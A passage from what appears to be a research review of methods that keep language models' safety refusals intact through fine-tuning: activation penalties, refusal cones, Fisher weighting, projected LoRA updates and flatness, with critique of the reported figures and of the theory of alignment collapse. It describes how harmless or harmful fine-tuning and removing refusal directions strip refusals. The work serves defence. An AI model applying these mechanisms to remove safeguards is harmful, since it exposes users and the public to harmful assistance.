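Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The safety examples alone lowered Llama 2's rate to 35.3%, so the penalty had an additional effect. These rates come from matching stock phrases, but GPT-4o's harmfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, mostly agree. Llama 2's average score rose from 1.20 to 3.33 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 1.39 with the warm-up. Llama 3 was an exception under an automated jailbreak called PAIR, scoring 3.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.50 after the warm-up.

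The warm-up can take a lot of compute. The Llama models needed about four extra passes over the data and Qwen2 needed about sixteen, although adding safety examples roughly halved these numbers.

Surprisingly, the protection lasted through ten passes without any penalty. Du and colleagues explain that the refusal direction drifts most at the start, when the loss is high and the updates are large. If so, any gentler start, such as a lower learning rate, might help. They tested neither a gentler start nor a penalty on a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on choosing the refusal direction.

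### RefusalGuard and the refusal cone

A single direction may not capture everything that refusals depend on. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a refusal cone, which consists of all the sums of a few directions with non-negative weights. They extract the cone from the aligned model before training. Let the columns of $B$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it at some layer. Four measures track what fine-tuning does to it:

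- Alignment is the cosine between a harmful prompt's activation $\mathbf{h}$ and its projection onto the cone's directions, which simplifies to $\|B^\top\mathbf{h}\| / \|\mathbf{h}\|$.
- Projected magnitude is $\|B^\top\mathbf{h}\|$ as a share of its starting value.
- Cone drift is $1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \cos\theta_i$, where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the original directions and those recomputed after training.
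- Interference is the share of the length of an activation's change that lies along the cone's directions.

With only one direction, cone drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine that Du and colleagues used.

Over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning without protection, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and its projected magnitude from 1.00 to 0.68. Cone drift rose from 0 to 0.31, interference from 0.12 to 0.46, and the attack success rate from 7% to 41%. These trends fit the idea that damage to the cone causes the loss of refusals, but many other things also change during training.

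The alignment figures make it unclear what the cone represents. A value of 0.91 means that 83% of an activation's squared length lies along the cone's directions. The cone seems to have only four directions, out of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so nearly everything else about the prompt would have to fit in the remaining 17%. Either the cone includes much besides refusal, or the calculation differs from the printed formula.

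RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations at selected layers. If an edit changes $\mathbf{h}$ to $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{l}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|B_l B_l^\top(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_l - \mathbf{h}_l)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The penalty adds little computation because the forward pass already computes the activation before and after each edit, so it needs no reference copy. But it covers only the edit made at each layer, not the changes that edit can cause in later layers, including changes along those layers' own refusal directions.

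The fairest test varies only $\lambda$, here on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| $\lambda$ | Cone drift | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% | 74.9% |

The strongest penalty returned the attack success rate to its level before training and lowered the task score by 3.2 points. The main comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect, because they compare RefusalGuard with LoRA, which has no penalty but also adapts the model differently. After training on school maths (GSM8K), the same Llama model refused 64.0% of AdvBench prompts with LoRA and 96.5% with RefusalGuard, while maths accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions or general instructions gave similar results. After training on just ten harmful examples, the refusal rate was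 29.5% with LoRA and 99.2% with RefusalGuard, but maths accuracy was lower with RefusalGuard (67.0%) than with LoRA (76.0%).

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also report harm scores that are hard to reconcile with the refusal rates. The RefusalGuard model trained on school maths refused 96.5% of AdvBench prompts, yet 24% of its responses received a maximum or near-maximum harm score. With LoRA, the figure was 42%, so by this measure RefusalGuard prevented less than half of the most harmful responses. Perhaps many responses began with a refusal and then gave harmful help, as Tian and colleagues saw in their coding model, or one of the measures is unreliable.

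### Fisher-weighted penalties

A model has billions of weights, and it is not obvious which ones refusals depend on. Fisher information gives an estimate. For a weight $\theta_i$, it is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over a set of prompts and the aligned model's own responses to them. If the prompts are harmful, $F_i$ is largest for the weights that most affect the probability of the model's refusals. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017 for preventing forgetting, uses these values to set a price on moving each weight:

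$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value. Moving a weight with $F_i = 100$ by 0.01 costs as much as moving one with $F_i = 1$ by 0.1.

For small changes in the weights, this sum approximates a KL penalty on the same harmful prompts, but it needs those prompts only once, before training starts. The approximation ignores interactions between weights and becomes less accurate as the weights move further from their starting values. The sum also requires storing two extra numbers for every weight, $F_i$ and $\theta_{0,i}$, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

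Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, apply the idea behind elastic weight consolidation to activations instead of weights. They argue that elastic weight consolidation is incompatible with LoRA because LoRA freezes the original weights. That claim is too strong, since one could still penalise the change that LoRA's added matrices effectively make to each original weight.

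Their experiments use guard models, which screen prompts on behalf of other models. From 80 prompts, half of them harmful, they compute 32 directions $U_l$ at each chosen layer, led by the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. The penalty is

$$\lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_l \big\| \hat F_l \odot U_l^\top\big(\mathbf{h}_l(x) - \mathbf{h}_l^0(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the change along each direction by that direction's weight in $\hat F_l$. The average runs over the 80 prompts, so this penalty directly covers harmful requests. The penalties in ProCon and RefusalGuard cover only the fine-tuning data, which may contain none. In return, each step needs extra passes through the model being trained and through a stored copy of the original.

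The penalty's strength $\lambda_t$ rises when its gradient conflicts with the task gradient. Smoothing limits each adjustment to 2.5%, and a run of about 190 steps allows only nine adjustments, so $\lambda_t$ can change by at most about a quarter.

Each weight in $\hat F_l$ is proportional to the average squared activation along its direction and involves no gradient, so it is not really Fisher information. The penalty is strongest along directions in which activations are large, whether or not refusals depend on them. Hossain and colleagues report no run with equal weights, so there is no evidence that the weighting helps.

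The most dramatic result was for Granite Guardian, IBM's two-billion-parameter guard model, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after three passes over 2,000 Alpaca examples. With the penalty, it fell to 75%. The test had only 20 harmful prompts, so these figures correspond to 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The model fine-tuned without the penalty did not comply with any of the prompts either, and phrase matching classed all its responses as ambiguous. It seems to have broken down rather than become willing to help.

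A software fault could also explain the collapse. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly 0.00, as did the similarity between the new activations and the original ones. Activations recorded as all zeros would produce both values. The result needs replication before it is treated as typical of harmless fine-tuning.

The results for WildGuard, another of the guard models, are more useful. Across four benchmarks, its attack success rate was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. But the penalty barely reduced drift along the protected directions, which averaged 17.21 in the last layer without the penalty and 17.17 with it. Limiting drift also should not make a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the penalty sharpened the boundary between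 harmful and harmless prompts, but they did not test harmless prompts, so the model may have refused more prompts of both kinds.

### Projecting the update after training

*Safe LoRA* (2024) identifies important weights by comparing a model before and after alignment. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model to get a matrix $V$. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it projects the update $\Delta W$ onto the space that the columns of $V$ span:

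$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The projection discards every part of the update outside this space, so it is a constraint rather than a penalty. It leaves training unchanged and adds little computation, but it requires the weights of both the base and the aligned model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which tests the method on several Llama and Qwen models, also has to tune a similarity threshold for it.

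If $V$ is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so $C$ is the identity matrix and removes nothing. To have any effect, the projection has to keep only the strongest directions in $V$ or use an approximation. The space also contains $-V$, an update that would undo the alignment completely, so the projection leaves that update unchanged. RefusalGuard does the opposite, penalising movement inside its safety-related space and allowing movement outside it.

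Du and colleagues included *Safe LoRA* in their comparison on Llama 2. They also ran a version with 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests added to the training data. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by task accuracy.

| Llama 2 7B | Harmless data | With 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 67.1% / 66.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 42.6% / 57.2% | 38.7% / 64.4% |
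| ProCon, light penalty | 28.8% / 66.2% | 56.0% / 65.6% |
| ProCon, warm-up | 20.5% / 66.4% | 39.8% / 66.8% |

On harmless data, ProCon was better on both measures. The original model's accuracy was 41.6%, so Safe LoRA's projection removed more than a third of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The harmful examples nearly doubled the attack success rate under both versions of ProCon but did not increase it under Safe LoRA. One would expect this because a stronger training signal can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. However, these results are for one model and come from ProCon's developers.

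*CSULoRA* (2026) softens the projection. It divides a finished update into four blocks, according to how the update lies relative to the strongest directions in $V$. It leaves the fully aligned block alone and shrinks the other three. The general form of the problem is to find the update closest to the original one, $\Delta W_0$, while paying for what remains in each unwanted block:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \|\Delta W - \Delta W_0\|^2 + \sum_b \lambda_b\,\|\Pi_b(\Delta W)\|^2,$$

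where $\Pi_b$ picks out block $b$. Because the blocks are perpendicular to one another, the solution multiplies each by $1/(1+\lambda_b)$. Half of a block survives when $\lambda_b = 1$ and a tenth when $\lambda_b = 9$. A hard projection is the limit as $\lambda_b$ grows without bound.

A penalty applied during training has another advantage over a projection applied afterwards, because the model can still learn the task another way. It can't compensate when part of a finished update is removed, which may be why Safe LoRA lost so much accuracy. One could also impose the constraint from the start of training. In RefusalGuard, for example, multiplying each edit by $I - B_l B_l^\top$ would remove its component along the refusal directions, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested only the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues tried a gradient projection, which also acts during training.

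### Flat regions in preference training

Training can also make safety less sensitive to changes in the weights. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with ShaPO. Like logits-SAM, ShaPO is a form of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), but it seeks a flat loss only with respect to a small set of weights $S$ linked to safety.

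To choose $S$, they first train a linear classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe responses by their activations in the last layer. Each neuron in the model adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and ShaPO selects the 1% of neurons whose vectors align best with the classifier. In training, SAM's first step moves only these weights, a distance $\rho$ along their gradient $g_S$, and the second step updates the whole model:

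$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|}\right).$$

This requires two forward and backward passes instead of one, so Yang and colleagues apply it only at intervals.

They argue that seeking flatness in all the weights can make a model less robust on unfamiliar prompts, because it also restrains weights that have nothing to do with safety. They tested this with DPO on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often the trained models gave harmful responses, according to two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and a guard model from Nvidia. The familiar prompts come from the training dataset, and the rates for unfamiliar prompts are averaged over four other benchmarks.

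| Where ShaPO seeks flatness | Familiar prompts, MD-Judge | Familiar prompts, Nvidia | Other benchmarks, MD-Judge | Other benchmarks, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain DPO) | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All weights | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Seeking flatness in randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference, so the choice of neurons matters. The tests of ProCon and RefusalGuard lack this kind of control. But seeking flatness everywhere was better than not seeking it at all, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The results therefore show at most that the selective version does slightly better on unfamiliar prompts, by 0.5 to 1.0 points, not that uniform regularisation harms robustness.

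The headline results look much stronger. On familiar prompts, MD-Judge classified 26.6% of responses as harmful after DPO and 2.8% after ShaPO. Most of this difference evidently comes from the underlying loss, because adding ShaPO to plain DPO gave a harmful response rate of 27.3%. Dr.DPO, a DPO variant built to withstand noisy labels, reached 4.4% without ShaPO.

Yang and colleagues trained base models on pairs that prefer safe responses, so they tested how to make a model safe, not how to keep it safe through later training. A flat solution might well survive later helpfulness training better, but testing that would need a separate experiment. Using ShaPO during the helpfulness training itself would be riskier, because it makes whatever the model learns from the preference data more stable. If refusals are labelled as rejected in that data, this could include the new compliance.

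### Geometric anchoring

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, use a similar perturbation to decide how much each preference pair should count. Their method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), keeps SimPO's margin, the chosen response's lead in average log-probability. For each batch, it finds the small change in the weights that most reduces the average margin. The changed model is the anchor, and a pair's anchor gap $\Gamma_i$ is how much its own margin falls under that change. The loss is

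$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\sigma(\beta\,\Gamma_i - \gamma),$$

which gives each pair a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i)$ in the update. Pairs whose margins fall sharply count for less. GAPO needs no preparation before training, but each step takes about twice as long as in SimPO.

GAPO's anchor moves with the model and has no connection to the original aligned model, so GAPO does nothing to pull a drifting model back. It can help when some labels are wrong. After Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels at random, the flipped pairs ended the first pass with 16.9% less weight on average than the others. GAPO also improved chat performance. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.7% with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO, but none of these tests measured refusals.

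GAPO would change SimPO's treatment of rejected refusals in two ways. SimPO gives extra weight to pairs that reject a refusal the model strongly prefers, and GAPO would remove that extra weight because its own weight depends only on the anchor gap. SimPO's weight also fades once the chosen response is far enough ahead, but GAPO's would not necessarily do so. A pair with a small anchor gap could therefore keep lowering a refusal's probability long after the model had learned to prefer the answer.

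### Which methods face a preference loss

The table shows how far these tests are from the case of an aligned model that loses refusals in preference training for helpfulness.

| Method | Form | Training in the tests | Safety measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCon | Penalty on activations | Supervised, on harmless or partly harmful data | Yes |
| RefusalGuard | Penalty on activation edits | Supervised, on harmless data or ten harmful examples | Yes |
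| Hossain and colleagues | Weighted penalty on activations | Supervised, on harmless data | Yes |
| Safe LoRA | Projection of weight updates | Supervised, on harmless or partly harmful data | Yes |
| ShaPO | Flatness in selected weights | DPO and variants, on safety pairs | Yes |
| GAPO | Reweighting of pairs | Preference training with a SimPO-style margin, on general pairs | No |

Only ShaPO combines a preference loss with a safety test, and it starts from models that have not yet learned to refuse. ProCon's penalty would be simple to add to SimPO, since the penalty depends only on activations and could apply to both the chosen and rejected responses.

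Preference data might suit such a penalty better than harmless supervised data. When the rejected response in a pair is a refusal, the training data contain both the harmful prompt and the refusal, so the penalty would cover the activations it is meant to protect. Du and colleagues found that ProCon worked better when the data included safety examples as well as harmless ones. But SimPO would also train the model directly against those refusals, and the light version of ProCon lost much of its effect when only 100 training examples opposed refusing.

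## Why a penalty can be satisfied while refusals fall

Every penalty on activations or weights depends on a choice of what to protect. If refusals also depend on something outside that choice, training can remove them while the penalty stays close to zero. Researchers disagree about how much of refusal a single direction captures, and some argue that training tends to start changing the model along the directions that matter for refusal, even if it avoids them at first.

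### A two-dimensional example

Suppose, in an invented example, that training can change a model in only two ways. Let $a$ be movement along the direction that a developer penalises, and $b$ movement at right angles to it. For one harmful prompt, the refusal margin changes by

$$\Delta m = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,b.$$

The developer has chosen fairly well, since the cosine between the penalised direction and the one that matters is 0.8. Preference training pulls both $a$ and $b$ towards −1, and the full objective is to minimise

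$$a + b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,a^2.$$

The first two terms represent the effect of training, the third keeps the step finite, and the last is the penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = -1/(1+\lambda)$ and $b = -1$.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | $a$ | $b$ | Penalty paid | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1 | 0 | −1.40 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1 | 0.125 | −1.00 |
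| 9 | −0.10 | −1 | 0.045 | −0.68 |
| 99 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.005 | −0.61 |
| Infinite | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.60 |

A stronger penalty stops nearly all movement along the chosen direction but has no effect on $b$. A developer who watched only the penalty would see it fall almost to zero at $\lambda = 99$, even though the margin has dropped by 0.61.

If the model refuses whenever the margin is positive, training without the penalty removes the refusal from every such prompt that starts with a margin below 1.4. Setting $\lambda = 9$ preserves the refusals for those that start between 0.68 and 1.4. But a prompt that starts at 0.5 loses its refusal however strong the penalty is, even if the penalty becomes an absolute constraint.

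### One refusal direction or several

Some evidence from real models suggests that one direction controls refusals, and some suggests that refusals depend on several. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in 13 chat models by removing a single direction from the activations. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) uses the same finding to strengthen refusals without fine-tuning, through a rank-one change to the weights (the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix).

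These results show that one direction is enough to control refusals, but they don't rule out other ways for refusals to fail. In the DPO runs by Bhalla and colleagues, harmful responses became more common even though the refusal direction kept most of its effect on refusals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

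When the cosine between two directions is 0.5, penalising movement along one still allows a lot of unpenalised movement along the other. Suppose a squared penalty covers direction A, and refusals of some other kind depend on direction B. Moving one unit along B incurs only a quarter of the penalty for moving one unit along A. Moving at right angles to A incurs no penalty, yet each unit of that movement can still change the model's position along B by 0.87.

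The same work contains some of the best evidence on the other side. Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations made three chat models refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, with much the same trade-off between the two. The models refused nearly everything at the highest strengths, which would hide differences between directions, but the trade-off was also similar at lower strengths. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of refusal, with some directions producing remarks about being an AI and others producing moral judgements. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder showed a core of features common to all 11 categories, plus others specific to a topic or style.

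Removing directions gave less clear-cut results. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing in a test that pooled the categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

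A developer who penalises a single direction should therefore probably compute it from a wide mixture of refused prompts. The low figures for the general safety direction are puzzling, because the same work reports that removing this direction makes safety refusals collapse. The makeup of the pooled test might explain part of the gap, but it can't easily explain Gemma's figure of 1.8%.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for cones of directions that control refusal. Its algorithm looks for perpendicular directions such that any sum of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal. It checks each cone by sampling 256 directions inside it, removing each from the activations and measuring the attack success rate. It found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. If the usual difference-in-means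 direction lay at equal angles to five perpendicular directions, its cosine with each would be only 0.45. But the search shows only that intervening along these directions can control refusals, and ordinary training might hardly move along most of them.

Perhaps one direction in a model's activations accounts for most of its refusal behaviour and others account for the rest. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how activations shifted as Llama 3 8B learned to refuse jailbreaks, and reports one dominant direction and several smaller ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, links this concentration in one direction to training data in which most refusals open with the same few words. A model trained on more varied refusals may spread refusal over more directions, which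 would make it harder both to remove with a single intervention and to protect with a single penalty.

None of this work used SimPO, and it does not show which of these directions a preference loss would move the model along. For a penalty, this matters more than the number of directions.

### Directions that refusals share with useful learning

Penalising the direction that refusals depend on may also fail if useful learning requires movement along it. In the two-dimensional example, the margin depends on movement along $(0.8, 0.6)$. Penalising that movement with $\lambda = 9$ limits the fall in the margin to 0.14, but it also cuts total movement in the direction training pushes, $-(a+b)$, from 2 to 0.24, compared with 1.1 under the original penalty. The two directions are almost parallel, so a penalty cannot block movement along one without blocking movement along the other.

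In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that real models are much like this. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the strongest directions in the difference as a candidate safety subspace, much as Safe LoRA does. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful answers, and projected the resulting update into or out of the subspace.

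The strongest directions in the subspace made both maths training and harmful training more effective. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed these directions from the mixed update, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. If the subspace were specific to safety, projection should have affected harmfulness much more than maths.

The figures for Qwen2.5-3B after training on the mixture show how little the choice of subspace helped. GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

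| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 61% | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuned, no projection | 73% | 1.99 |
| Projection with half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Projection with half of the directions from a random matrix | 64% | 1.57 |

The projection based on alignment kept a third of the gain in maths and about two fifths of the rise in harmfulness. The random projection did at least as well. But harmfulness rose by only half a point in the first place, so the test is not very sensitive.

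Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the dominant directions of different updates. The strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and maths, even though harmful fine-tuning partly undoes alignment. When they started from models tuned specifically for safety, the strongest overlap was between safety and maths. They repeated the weight experiments on a model made safe with DPO alone and got the same results, but they did not test SimPO.

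Their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable goes too far. The difference between an aligned model and its base contains everything that alignment training taught, including how to follow instructions, so we should expect the main directions of that difference to help with maths too. Their test on activations measured only whether harmful and harmless prompts produce activations that vary along the same main directions. Two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have clearly different averages, and the refusal direction is a difference between averages. Aziz and colleagues could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by their position along such a direction.

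The experiments are still a serious problem for methods that derive a safety subspace from weight differences. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report a related problem in *AsFT*, finding that weight changes at right angles to the difference between aligned and unaligned models quickly damage safety. In the two-dimensional example, $b$ would then have a large effect on the margin, so a penalty on movement along the alignment direction would miss the more dangerous changes.

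### Intact activations and lost refusals

Refusing takes at least two steps inside a model. Earlier layers have to represent the request as harmful, and later layers have to turn that representation into a refusal. A penalty on the first step does not protect the second.

As a minimal example, let $h$ be the position of a prompt's activation along the refusal direction, and let the refusal margin be $w h$, where later layers determine $w$. With $h = 2$ and $w = 1.5$, the margin is 3 and the model refuses. If training leaves $h$ unchanged but changes $w$ to −0.5, the margin becomes −1 and the model complies. A penalty on changes in $h$ would be zero throughout.

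*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures how sensitive safe behaviour is to small changes in each part of the model, and finds that harmless fine-tuning makes this sensitivity more concentrated in the late feed-forward layers. It argues that the model's internal representation of safety survives, but the mapping from it to a refusal breaks down. This would fit the results of Aziz and colleagues, whose models could represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

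Its experiments also count against the simpler explanation that safety is lost because of a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Such examples can be enough to cause the damage, but models lost a comparable amount of safety without them, so removing suspicious examples might not help much. These results come from fine-tuning on harmless data, not from SimPO, and a preference loss that treats refusals as the rejected responses could damage the representation as well as the mapping.

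In practice, training could penalise changes at every layer, as ProCon does, or add a penalty on the output. Even a penalty at every layer constrains only where activations lie, not the final step that converts them to token probabilities.

### Alignment collapse

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that training at first leaves safety alone, then curves towards the directions that safety depends on. The paper starts from the observation that harmless fine-tuning often damages safety. This is surprising if safety depends on a small number of directions among billions of weights, because a random update should barely move the weights along them. In a model with three billion weights, a 100-dimensional subspace would be expected to contain only about one part in 30 million of a random update's squared length.

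Their answer is that gradients change as the model moves. Consider another invented example, in which $x$ is movement that improves the new task and $y$ is movement along a direction that refusals depend on. Let the training loss be

$$L(x, y) = -x + c\,xy.$$

At the start, both are zero and the gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so training moves only along $x$. A check for conflict with safety would find none. Once $x$ is positive, though, the term $cxy$ makes it worthwhile to lower $y$. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $-ct^2/2$. If the damage to refusals is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, it comes to

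$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so damage too small to notice early on can suddenly become serious, even if the data and learning rate don't change.

Springer and colleagues generalise this to a whole model. They define damage as the fall in the expected log-probability of ideal responses. For small changes $\delta$ in the weights, it is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe behaviour. Its diagonal holds the per-weight values that elastic weight consolidation uses. Let $P$ be the projection onto the most sensitive directions of $F$, let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and let $\nabla g$ be its matrix of second derivatives. The theory has three conditions:

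- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$ lies in a few directions, and each of these is at least $\lambda$ in strength.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient hardly touches those directions, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
- **Curvature coupling.** The gradient turns towards them as training proceeds, with $\|F^{1/2} P\, \nabla g\, g\| \ge \gamma$.

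The product $\nabla g\, g$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes along the path, and in the example above it points along $y$. Under these conditions, after training time $t$,

$$\|F^{1/2} P\,\delta(t)\| \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

The damage is about half the square of the left side, so it is proportional to $\gamma^2 t^4$. Springer and colleagues write it as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but their formal definition of $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity.

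A more important weakness of the proof is that its formula for the damage leaves out an error of order $\|\delta\|^3$. Since the weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, this error can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law requires the error to be smaller than that, and the two main theorems don't show that it is.

The theory also assumes the model begins with exactly the ideal probabilities for safe behaviour, so any change counts as damage. In practice, movement along a sensitive direction could make a model refuse harmful requests more often. In the theory, training also follows a smooth path of steepest descent, whereas developers usually use Adam with finite steps.

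Springer and colleagues conclude that damage is inevitable under their conditions, and that methods based on first-order projections can only postpone it. The second claim does not follow for every method, because their theorem describes training without a penalty or projection. In the $x$ and $y$ example with $c = 1$, $y$ reaches −0.54 at $t = 1$. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{9}{2}y^2$ throughout training limits it to about −0.1, because the penalty counteracts the change as soon as $y$ starts to move. Removing the $y$ component from every update would keep it at zero. The argument is strongest against methods that check gradients only once, before training. A penalty or projection that acts at every step fails only if the sensitive directions rotate or the developer chose the wrong ones.

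Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, training either LoRA adapters or all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
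| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

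Llama's harmfulness score fell slightly, to 1.10, after LoRA training on summaries or maths problems. Training on maths problems did far more damage to Qwen than to Llama, so a task that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, which is essentially $\delta^\top F\delta$ for the finished update. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the more harmful datasets from the harmless ones fairly well, but it did not separate out the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. It did not work for LoRA. A developer can compute the score without running a safety test, but only after training, because it requires the change in weights.

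The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is weaker than it looks. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe responses after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 dimensions. With one gradient per response, the estimate cannot have more than 100 nonzero directions, so the method itself accounts for some of the apparent concentration of sensitivity in a few directions. The quartic law remains a theoretical prediction because they did not measure curvature coupling, which they think would take too much computation, and because comparing finished models does not test how damage grows over time.

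Some separate evidence suggests that curvature matters. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a very small model, and then resumes training on pretraining data. It splits the change in the fine-tuning loss at each step into a first-order part and a curvature part. The curvature part mattered more when the earlier training had used a higher proportion of fine-tuning data. But this is the curvature of the behaviour being forgotten, which corresponds to $F$, not the curvature of the new task, which makes training change direction.

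Springer and colleagues did not test SimPO either. When a preference pair rejects a refusal, the SimPO gradient pushes against refusals from the first step, so initial orthogonality would not hold. By their analysis, damage would then grow with the square of training time instead of the fourth power, so it would be larger at the start and easier to detect. Fourth-power growth is more relevant to pairs like the one about wine stains, where the first gradient may have almost no effect on refusals.

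### Drift back towards an earlier model

If the right direction is hard to find by comparing prompts, the model's training history could help identify it. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that a long early phase of training gives a model dominant patterns of behaviour, that later alignment moves it only a short distance from them, and that further fine-tuning tends to move it part of the way back. The paper defines a reversion direction in activation space that points from the aligned model towards this earlier behaviour.

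In the main experiments, the cosine between the model's drift and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. A cosine of 0.65 means that about 42% of the drift's squared length lay along this one direction. The cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions in all 24 comparisons. That threshold is easy to exceed, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular and real activations vary mostly along a few directions. The size of the cosine is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison that the drift follows this direction.

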